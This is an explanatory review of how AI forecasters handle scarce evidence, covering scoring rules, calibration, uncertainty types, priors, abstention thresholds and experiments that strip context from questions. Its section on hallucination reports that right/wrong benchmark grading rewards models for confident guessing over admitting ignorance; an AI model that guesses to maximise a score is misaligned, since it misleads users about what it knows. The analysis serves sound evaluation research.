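# Do AI Forecasters Recognize When They Have Too Little Information?

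## What it means for a forecaster to have too little information

A machine forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities or ranges for future events, such as a 30% chance of rain on Sunday or a wheat price between two figures. People use these systems to forecast weather, electricity demand, prices, elections and wars. The evidence for a forecast may come from the data the system learned from, news it retrieves when someone asks, or records of similar past cases. On a data-poor question, the forecaster has little relevant evidence from any of these sources. It can still produce a number, which looks the same as one based on years of records. Researchers use a few ideas from statistics and meteorology to test whether machine forecasters respond to having so little evidence.

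### Kinds of machine forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) divides forecasting into two approaches. Statistical forecasting builds a mathematical model from tables of figures or from simulation. Judgmental forecasting reasons from unstructured material, such as news articles and scientific reports, to a probability. In the paper's example, a firm wants to know whether a property will gain value. Sales of similar properties fit easily into a statistical model, but a news report that a nearby building has started to tilt is hard to include, even though the direction of its effect on the price is obvious.

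Numerical models work statistically. A weather service simulates the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points and derives a probability of rain from the spread of results. *Radar Maxima* (2025) assesses forecasts of heavy rain based on such a set of simulations. Other numerical models learn only from past figures, like the electricity-demand forecaster in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026).

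Language models make judgmental forecasts. In the simplest setup, the model receives only the question and answers from what it learned in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models this way on 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. A model set up as an agent can also search for information. Alur and colleagues built a system that runs several agents on the same question. Each agent chooses its own queries to a news database, reads the results and searches again. A supervisor agent then looks for points on which the others disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and gives one probability. On one benchmark, the system scored as well as superforecasters, people selected for sustained top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

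### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure for yes/no events is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that older scoring systems encouraged forecasters to state something other than what they expected. His version added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so its figures are double today's. Squaring the gap removes the incentive to misstate. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which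 is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

Invented forecasts can illustrate two further ideas, calibration and sharpness. Suppose rain falls on 30 of 100 days in a town, and three people forecast each day's chance of rain. Anna knows only the town's long-run record. Ben can read a weather map. Carla reads the same map but rounds every forecast to 0% or 100%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rain followed on | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
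|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 30 of 100 days | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% on 20 days, 15% on 80 days | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Carla | 100% on Ben's 20 days, 0% on the other 80 | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Anna and Ben are both calibrated. For example, it rains nine times in ten when Ben forecasts a 90% chance. Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened) towards 0% or 100%. Anna's forecasts have no sharpness, Ben's are fairly sharp, and Carla's are sharper than the weather map can support. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. They call someone like Anna, who always gives the long-run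 distribution, a climatological forecaster.

Carla is overconfident but still beats Anna on the Brier score, because the map is informative. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses a decomposition by Murphy that separates the effect of information from the effect of overconfidence. Every forecaster starts from 0.21, the score for knowing only the base rate. Telling wet days from dry ones lowers Ben's and Carla's scores by 0.09, and Carla's rounding raises hers by 0.02. The Brier skill score expresses the improvement over the base rate as a proportion, which is 43% for Ben and 33% for Carla. So a forecaster can have a respectable Brier score and still claim far more certainty than the evidence allows.

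Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. For multiple-choice questions, the analyst compares the model's confidence in its chosen answers with the share of those answers that were right. A model can have a low error without knowing much. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown ten animal pictures, seven of them cats, and has zero calibration error because it answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence.

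Opposite errors can also cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If seven of ten events forecast at 60% happen, and six of ten forecast at 70%, a bin holding all twenty has an average forecast of 65% and a frequency of 65%, so it shows no error. Similarly, a model that is underconfident on well-covered subjects and overconfident on obscure ones may look well calibrated across a whole benchmark, and only a separate tally of the data-poor questions would reveal the problem.

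### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Suppose a town held a council election between two candidates on Thursday. Officials have counted the votes, but no newspaper has printed the result. A forecaster asked on Friday who won may have no better answer than 50%, but a phone call to the town hall would settle the question. Now suppose the question is whether the price of a heavily traded share will be higher in a month. A forecaster with years of prices and the company's full accounts may still end up near 50%, because traders have already acted on whatever those records reveal. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, treats the short-term direction of such prices as close to a coin flip, which no search can resolve.

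Researchers call doubt about the election epistemic, or reducible, because more information would remove it, while doubt about the share is aleatoric, or irreducible, because no information available beforehand would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same contrast between tossing a coin and being asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary would help only with the Swahili question.

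Many questions involve both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a die, where a person could find out how many sides it has but not which number a fair die will show. In a simulated example from Gneiting and colleagues, the state of the atmosphere shifts the expected value of some quantity each day by a random amount with variance 1, and the quantity then varies around that value with variance 1. A forecaster who can observe the atmosphere should give a distribution with variance 1. One who cannot should centre the forecast on the long-run average and give it variance 2. Half of the second forecaster's uncertainty is reducible, and the ranges should be about 41% wider (a factor of the square root of 2). These wider ranges contain the outcome as often as they should, whereas ranges as narrow as the first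 forecaster's would make the second overconfident.

The border between the two kinds of doubt depends on what information counts as obtainable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of data points that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once the learner receives a second. The second measurement removes doubt that no number of extra examples could have removed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise observes that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. On the night before a company's results, the share price is a coin flip to an outsider but more predictable to the finance director. Aggarwal classes rain ten days ahead as unknowable, but concedes that numerical weather models have modest skill at that range.

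A model that gives 50% for the share and 95% for a candidate in the unreported election has accounted for chance but not for its own lack of information. It would still get full marks in an experiment that used only share prices.

### Three ways for evidence to be thin

A language model's training data may contain little about the subject of a question. Without search, the model depends on that data, which covers a US presidential election at great length but most council elections hardly at all, and which stops at a cutoff date. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that the forecasting ability of language models is highly uneven, and attributes this partly to data coverage and partly to how prompts are framed.

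A forecaster's search may find little information. Alur and colleagues report that single runs of their forecaster are unstable, partly because a run can miss a key piece of information. An empty result is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that nothing has happened or that nobody covers the subject. In a transcript from *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a model working on a question about corporate leadership writes that the absence of recent news "increases confidence". That is a fair inference for a large listed company, because the press would report a resignation, but a forecaster can infer almost nothing from a lack of news about a small private firm.

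There may also be few or no comparable past cases, which is the usual problem for numerical models. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* explains that reducible uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and should rise again when conditions fall outside the range of those data, as happens with electricity demand in extreme weather. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a harder case. A series of tosses can be used to estimate a coin's bias and how uncertain that estimate is. But if someone may swap the coin between tosses, the estimate of uncertainty becomes as doubtful as the estimate of bias.

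These shortages do not always occur together. The council election has almost no coverage, but thousands of earlier council elections supply a base rate. A country's first withdrawal from a currency union would get heavy coverage, but because it has no precedent, searching the news would give an agent very little basis for estimating a probability.

### Weight of evidence

Weight of evidence is how much relevant evidence there is, regardless of which way it points. The idea comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called it the weight of argument. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance of evidence for guilt or innocence.

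A single probability does not show how much information the forecaster had. Suppose two ferry routes each have a 20% forecast that tomorrow's sailing will be cancelled. On the old route, the forecast is based on 200 cancellations in 1,000 sailings. The other route opens this week, so the forecaster guesses 20% from general knowledge, which is perhaps equivalent to having seen at most one cancellation in five sailings. If today's sailing on each route is then cancelled, the forecast for the old route should stay at about 20% (201 in 1,001), while the forecast for the new route should rise to 33% (2 in 6).

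Statisticians often describe such a state of knowledge with a Beta distribution, a curve over possible values of the underlying chance. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compares Beta(30, 20) with Beta(3, 2), which both have an average of 60%. The standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for the first and 20 for the second, because the numbers in brackets act like counts of past events and non-events, and the first has larger counts. Two forecasters with these distributions would both forecast 60% and receive the same score whether or not the event happens, so a model that learns only from single outcomes can't learn how firm its probabilities should be.

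Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the limiting case by comparing a coin known to be fair with one about which nothing is known. For both coins, the right forecast of heads on the first toss is 50%. After one head, it stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 67% for the unknown coin, if every bias was equally likely at the start. To tell the two states of knowledge apart, someone therefore has to ask the forecaster for more than one number, or supply new evidence and see how far the forecast moves.

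### Why 50% is not the neutral answer

50% is rarely the natural way to express ignorance, though the coin examples make it look that way. A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular case usually knows something about similar cases, and Brier advised forecasters with no skill to give the climatological rate. In his illustration, rain fell on three of ten occasions. On today's scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. A somewhat wrong base rate of 20% would have scored 0.22, so even a rough estimate is useful.

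The gap grows when events are rare. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), questions on whether a big institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. If the true rate were 3 in 100, a forecaster who always gave 3% would have an average Brier score of 0.03, against 0.25 for one who always gave 50%. Although 3% looks extreme, it is the modest forecast here, because giving 50% means claiming, with no evidence, that this plan is about 17 times as likely to go ahead as others like it. In a race with eight candidates, 50% can't be neutral either, because giving it to each candidate would make the chances add up to 400%.

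*What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) traces the surplus of 50% answers in some surveys to people using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know, rather than to give a numerical chance. Language models also shift their forecasts toward 50%, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the evidence. Alur and colleagues describe events with a true probability of about 85% for which models give something like 60%, and they suspect that training on human feedback is the cause.

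### Observable signs of recognition

Researchers cannot read recognition off a single forecast. They look for behaviour that changes as evidence gets thinner, and a sign counts only if it varies in this way, since a model that attaches a warning to every forecast has not told anyone which ones to doubt. The main candidates are these:

- Forecasts close to the base rate. These are easy to check wherever a base rate exists, but they are also correct on irreducible questions for which the evidence is ample.
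- Wider ranges. Numerical models often produce a whole distribution, so their ranges are there to inspect. Language models have to be asked, as in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), whose prompt requests a lower figure, an upper figure and the most likely value.
- More spread across repeated answers to the same question, which researchers summarise as response entropy. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, ask a model many times whether a hypothesis is true and turn the tally into a Beta distribution. Seven yeses in ten answers give Beta(8, 4), and seventy in a hundred give the much narrower Beta(71, 31), although the model has learned nothing in between. The split between answers may carry information about the evidence. The width of the curve partly reflects how often someone asked.
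- Further search before answering. This is the right response to the unreported election and a waste of effort on the share price.
- A stated caveat, or a low stated confidence (the probability a model writes down for its own answer). Caveats cost nothing. One model in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* remarks that "unexpected events can always intervene" and leaves its confidence at 0.85.
- Abstention, meaning that the model declines to forecast, which is sometimes the best course and sometimes not, depending on what an error would cost. It can appear only where the format allows it. Aggarwal offers models three actions: answer, search or decline. The prompt without tools in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instead instructs the model to commit to numbers, so a model with no evidence can show it only through the probability it gives.

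## What theory says a forecaster should do when evidence is thin

In simple cases, probability theory determines how a forecast should change as evidence gets thinner. This gives a standard for judging AI forecasters, though parts of it depend on choices the mathematics does not settle.

### A short record

Suppose a gauge on one river has recorded no floods in two years, and a gauge on another has recorded none in 50. A forecaster who uses the observed frequency as the chance of a flood next year would give 0% for both rivers, ignoring how much longer the second record is.

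The usual remedy is to start from a prior and update it with the record. The prior is a distribution over the possible values of the yearly chance of a flood, before anyone looks at the record. If it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a record of *s* floods in *n* years gives a forecast of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula in the 18th century. It adds one imaginary year with a flood and one without to the record. The forecast is 1/4 for the river with two years of data and 1/52, or about 2%, for the river with 50.

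The same calculation gives a range for the yearly chance of a flood. After *n* years without one, the probability that the yearly chance exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*) raised to the power *n* + 1. The 95% upper bound, where this probability falls to 5%, is 0.63 for the short record and 0.057 for the long one. After two years without a flood, there is still a one-in-eight probability that the river floods in more than half of all years.

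The forecast for the short record depends heavily on the prior. The table compares the uniform prior with two alternatives, all written as Beta distributions. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The last prior suits a forecaster who knows that similar rivers flood about one year in 20 and treats that knowledge as equal to 20 years of observation.

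| Prior | Forecast after 2 years without a flood | Forecast after 50 years without a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 25% | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 17% | 1.0% |
| Similar rivers, Beta(1, 19) | 4.5% | 1.4% |

After two years the forecasts range from 4.5% to 25%, so they depend mostly on the prior. After 50 years they all lie between 1% and 2%. When data are scarce, choosing a sensible set of comparable cases therefore matters more than reading the short record correctly. The uniform prior is a poor choice for floods because it implies a forecast of 50% before any data arrive. A prior that rules out floods is worse, because no later flood could change it. For this reason the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that can't be proved or disproved by logic alone.

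The width of the range can change a point forecast too. Suppose an insurer asks for the chance of at least one flood in the next ten years. Treating 25% as the true yearly chance gives 94%. Averaging over all the yearly chances consistent with two years without a flood gives 77%, because the river may hardly ever flood. For the river with 50 years of data, the two methods give 18% and 16%.

All these figures hold only if the yearly chance stays constant and each year is independent of the others. If engineers straightened the river ten years ago, most of the 50-year record predates the change, so the forecaster has less evidence than the length of the record suggests.

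### No information about the individual case

A forecaster may know the base rate well but have nothing that distinguishes one question from the next. Its forecasts are then statistically independent of the outcomes, and the expected Brier score is

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*m* − *b*)² + *v*,

where *b* is the base rate, *m* is the average forecast and *v* is the variance of the forecasts. The forecaster can do nothing about *b*(1 − *b*), the variance of the outcomes. The squared bias, (*m* − *b*)², disappears if the forecasts average out at the base rate. The variance *v* disappears only if every forecast is the same.

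If the base rate is 20%, a forecaster that says 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16. If it instead says 80% on a randomly chosen fifth of the questions and 5% on the rest, its forecasts still average 20%, so there is no bias, but their variance of 0.09 raises the score to 0.25, which is as bad as saying 50% every time. An uninformed forecaster should therefore keep its forecasts constant, and an average close to the base rate does not show that it has done so.

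Usually the evidence is weak rather than absent. The formula then has another term, −2*c*, where *c* is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and varying the forecasts improves the score only if 2*c* is larger than *v*. Suppose the event follows 35% of the forecasts of 80% and about 16% of the forecasts of 5%. This forecaster can tell likelier cases from less likely ones, yet scores 0.205, which is worse than ignoring the evidence and always saying 20%. Forecasts only a quarter as far from the base rate, at 35% and about 16%, would score 0.154, which is better than either, so this evidence justifies only small adjustments.

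So forecasts on data-poor questions should cluster more tightly around the base rate than forecasts on well-documented ones. A fair test has to compare questions of the same kind, because a forecaster who gives 3% for one kind of event and 40% for another may only know that their base rates differ. The variance term also includes inconsistency, such as noise in human forecasts or a language model's varying answers to the same question. Averaging several answers removes some of that variance without adding knowledge.

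### When declining pays

A forecaster that may decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and refusals. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *d* for declining. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so declining is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *d*. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for declining, the forecaster should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

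In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this rule into a way of grading tests. The instructions state a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

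| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model with 80% confidence should therefore answer when *t* is 0.75, for an expected gain of 0.2 points, and decline when *t* is 0.9, where answering loses a full point on average. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

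These calculations assume that the model's confidence is accurate. Terven and colleagues point out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model accurately estimates its own chance of being right. A model that puts its chance at 80% when it is really 60% will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points a question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that researchers have also struggled to train one model to follow whatever threshold a user states.

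When a system can decline questions, coverage is the share it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why comparing systems requires both. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives far fewer right answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Researchers therefore vary the confidence threshold for answering and plot risk against coverage. They can then compare systems at the same coverage, or by the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better.

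Suppose a model can correctly answer 54 of 60 well-documented questions and 18 of 40 data-poor ones. If it answers all 100, its risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 28%. If it declines the data-poor questions, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 10%. If it instead declines 40 questions at random, coverage also falls to 60%, but the expected risk stays at 28%. The expected number of wrong answers still falls from 28 to about 17 because the model answers fewer questions. A drop in the number of errors therefore doesn't show that a model has recognised which questions it knows little about.

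A system that must guarantee its error rate may also have to abstain when its record is short. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a group of questions only if an upper bound on its error rate for that group, calculated from past cases, is below a set limit. Even if a model has made no errors, it takes 29 past answers to establish with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10%. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 cases. A guarantee on the average error rate does not ensure that every group stays within the limit. When they moderately changed the mix of questions and used a single threshold for all groups, the error rate of at least one group exceeded the limit in 47% of trials.

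Chow's rule depends on the chance of error, whatever its source. If only 3% of announced plans of some kind go ahead on time, a forecaster can answer "no" with 97% confidence and pass a threshold of 0.9 without any evidence about the plan in question. A forecaster predicting the toss of a fair coin will never pass a threshold of 0.75, even with a long record of past tosses. A model can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still answer data-poor questions while declining well-documented ones. Its refusals are evidence of whether it recognizes missing information only if the experiment separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

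### Why systems may fall short

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". This is the grading rule above with *t* set to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to select data, training methods and models, which the paper argues favours models that guess.

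Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, it would average −0.56 points per question, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

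In February 2026, the same team tested four recent frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the grading rule and its penalty for errors stated in the prompt. The models mostly declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have beaten them.

The 2025 paper traces some errors to pretraining, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one from the others. The paper uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts the model has not seen. In this method, the share of a sample made up of facts that appear only once estimates the chance that the next fact will be new. A model that imitates its training text will state birthdays about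 as often as the text does, including for people whose birthdays it has not seen. For those people, it can only guess among 365 dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more wrong.

The full bound is looser because it subtracts three terms: 2/364, where 364 is the number of possible wrong dates; (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of facts in the sample; and a measure of the model's miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model, these subtractions reduce the 20% to a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 8% for a million facts and 18% for a hundred million.

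This argument covers pretrained models that imitate text faithfully. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid such errors, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as avoidable. The mathematics also depends on how "fact" is defined. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything the source documents might contain, true or not. That version also left out prompts and refusals, which the 2025 paper adds.

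It applies less directly to forecasting. No training document contains the result of next year's election, so the bound applies to the names, dates and past results behind a forecast rather than to the forecast itself. The argument about grading is also much weaker when a model can state a probability, because under the Brier score an uninformed forecaster does best by giving the base rate. Right/wrong grading could still matter if models learn to guess on factual questions and then do the same in forecasts, but the proof does not show that they do. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because under right/wrong grading an agent whose search finds nothing still does better by guessing than by admitting it.

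Numerical models have a separate problem, caused by their structure. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study neural networks that sort inputs into classes using ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its score for each class changes linearly with the input. An input moved far enough in almost any direction enters a region with no outer edge. As it moves farther, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the network's confidence, which is calculated from those gaps, approaches 100%.

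Suppose a network of this kind classifies days as having high or normal electricity demand. Its two scores are equal at 30°C, and the gap between them grows by 0.5 with each further degree. Its confidence in high demand is then 73% at 32°C, 99.3% at 40°C and 99.995% at 50°C, even if its training data stop at 35°C. High demand may well be the right prediction, but the network would be just as confident if offices closed at 50°C and demand collapsed. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only makes confidence rise more slowly. Chow's rule does not help either, because the network is most confident on the unfamiliar inputs.

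The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a pixel's brightness has a maximum. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, because they read words from a fixed vocabulary, and a question about an obscure council election may look much like one about a famous contest. Hein and colleagues prove that, unlike the networks in the theorem, radial basis function networks fall to an even split between the classes, because their units respond only to inputs near their training examples. They also trained ordinary networks to give even confidence on images of random noise. This lowered confidence on other unfamiliar images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

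### Abstaining or giving the base rate

Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI guidance that ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A probability does not fit this ranking, because a 25% forecast of a flood is neither right nor wrong when the flood comes. The Brier score already rewards an uninformed forecaster for stating the base rate, so it is unclear why a forecaster should ever abstain.

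The main argument for always giving a number is that people have to make decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to buy insurance or close a road will, if the forecaster declines, act on some other estimate, which may be worse. Abstention also makes scores easier to manipulate. Ben, the map reader in the earlier rain example, scores 0.12 over 100 days. He could improve this to 0.09 without becoming a better forecaster by forecasting only on the 20 days when he expects rain.

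Giving only a number also has a drawback, because people use forecasts to decide what to investigate as well as how to act. Suppose a relief agency can spend €30,000 each year to move supplies into a district, which would prevent a loss of €100,000 if a flood came. Moving them is worthwhile if the chance of a flood that year is above 30%. Two districts both have a forecast of 25%, one based on two years without a flood and a uniform prior, the other on 50 floods in 200 years. The agency should leave the supplies where they are in both cases, and it needs only the number to decide that.

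Suppose the agency could pay for a survey of old flood marks that would reveal the true yearly chance. In the district with two years of data, there is about one chance in three that the true figure is above 30%, and knowing the true figure would save the agency about €6,000 a year on average. In the district with 200 years of data, the survey would almost certainly leave the decision unchanged and would be worth only about €100. The agency cannot see this difference from two forecasts of 25%. A refusal to answer would not help, because the agency would then lack the 25% as well. It needs the forecast along with some indication of how much evidence supports it, such as a range for the yearly chance or the length of the record.

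Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard warnings of low confidence, in which case it may be safer to withhold the answer. Declining also makes more sense when a better-informed source is available. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. A forecaster without search could usefully hand over the question about the unreported council election, but not the one about next month's share price.

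*I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes questions that have no supportable answer, where refusing is correct, from questions with a checkable answer that the model may not know. A forecasting question fits neither description well, because nobody has the answer yet but the forecaster can often give a base rate. If the base rate is in doubt, as with the first country to leave a currency union, any single figure depends mostly on the prior. The forecaster should then give a wide range and name the comparison it relies on.

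## Experiments that remove information from factual questions

Most experiments on how language models handle missing information ask a factual question, remove the sentence that contains the answer, and ask again. This is possible because the experimenter knows the answer and often knows which sentence contains it. A model that can't supply the answer from memory should then become less certain or decline to answer. For a forecast, such as whether a river will flood next year, nobody can look up how certain the forecaster should have been.

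### Shortening the passage

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested whether a model's answers vary more as it sees less of the evidence. The test used one question about each of 400 passages from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a short phrase from the accompanying passage. Van Buuren gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or no passage. The model answered each question ten times at each length, in one to three words.

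Two measures summarise the ten answers. Agreement is the share that match the most common answer. The paper calls this "confidence", although the model never states a probability. Response entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of the ten that give a particular answer. It is 0 if all ten match and 2.3 if all ten differ. If five answers match and the other five share a different answer, agreement is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If the other five all differ, agreement is still 0.5 but entropy is 1.50.

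Across all 400 questions, accuracy fell and entropy rose with each cut to the passage. For 148 questions, the answer clearly depended on the passage. With the whole passage, the model answered each of these correctly all ten times. With no passage, accuracy fell to 0.05, but agreement fell only to 0.52, so using agreement as the chance of being right would have overestimated accuracy about tenfold.

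Entropy looks better in this subset partly because van Buuren selected questions whose answers varied widely without the passage. In the full sample, which gives a fairer comparison, entropy accounted for 24% of the variation in accuracy between questions when the model had half the passage, and agreement accounted for 19%. Even entropy, the better guide, left most of the variation unexplained.

The reason becomes clearer when the questions are sorted by what happens without the passage. Van Buuren describes three patterns and illustrates them with questions about Super Bowl 50, the 2016 final of American football's professional league:

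- **Memorized** (54 questions). The model gives the same correct answer with or without the passage. It names the Denver Broncos as one of the teams either way.
- **Uncertain** (175 questions). The answers scatter. Without the passage, the model offers several themes for the event, including "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions". The true theme was "Golden anniversary".
- **Biased** (41 questions). The model repeats one wrong answer. Asked what AFC stands for, it answers "American Football Conference" with the passage and settles on the Asian Football Confederation without it.

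The other 130 questions fit none of these patterns. The biased questions, about 10% of the total, are the most troublesome because their entropy is close to zero, as it is for memorized facts. Of the 95 questions in those two groups, the model was consistently wrong on 43%. Asking another hundred times or using a different measure of spread would not help detect these errors, because the answers barely vary. Such errors can arise when the model treats an ambiguous abbreviation as a clear one, as it did with AFC. The Asian Football Confederation is a real organisation with those initials.

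### Relevant text that does not contain the answer

A forecaster with a search tool usually has articles on the right subject, but they may not settle the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage placing Ali in Paris is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, it becomes sufficient. A system can apply this definition before responding because it doesn't require knowing the true answer.

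A language model can also label whether the context is sufficient. With one worked example in its instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 pairs of questions and contexts. The team deliberately made these pairs hard, often by including closely related text that did not answer the question. People judged the context sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. Five models then answered the questions.

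| Model | Abstained, sufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 50% | 14% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 62% | 13% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 54% | 3% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 73% | 18% | 19% |
| Gemma 27B | 3% | 56% | 25% | 35% |

All five models abstained far more often on questions with insufficient context, but they still answered between 27% and 50% of them. For every model except GPT-4o, more than 70% of those answers were wrong. On larger standard collections, which Joren and colleagues labelled automatically, wrong answers often outnumbered abstentions.

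Insufficient context may cause a model to give more wrong answers than no context. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident. But the two rates probably cover different questions, because the charts in the original paper give the first for a whole collection of questions and the second only for those with insufficient context, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

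In the same research, Gemini 1.5 Pro was tested on FreshQA, a collection of questions about facts that change over time. It abstained on every question when it had no context, and on only 18.6% when it had some. Most of that drop is what a good system should show, because 77% of the contexts contained enough information to answer the question.

A model can also know enough to answer a question when the context is insufficient. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, the larger models correctly answered over a third of the questions that had insufficient context. Some were yes/no questions that a guess would get right half the time. For others, the model remembered the missing fact, or the text supplied one step of the reasoning and the model knew the rest. So a search that returns little is a warning only if the model doesn't already know the subject.

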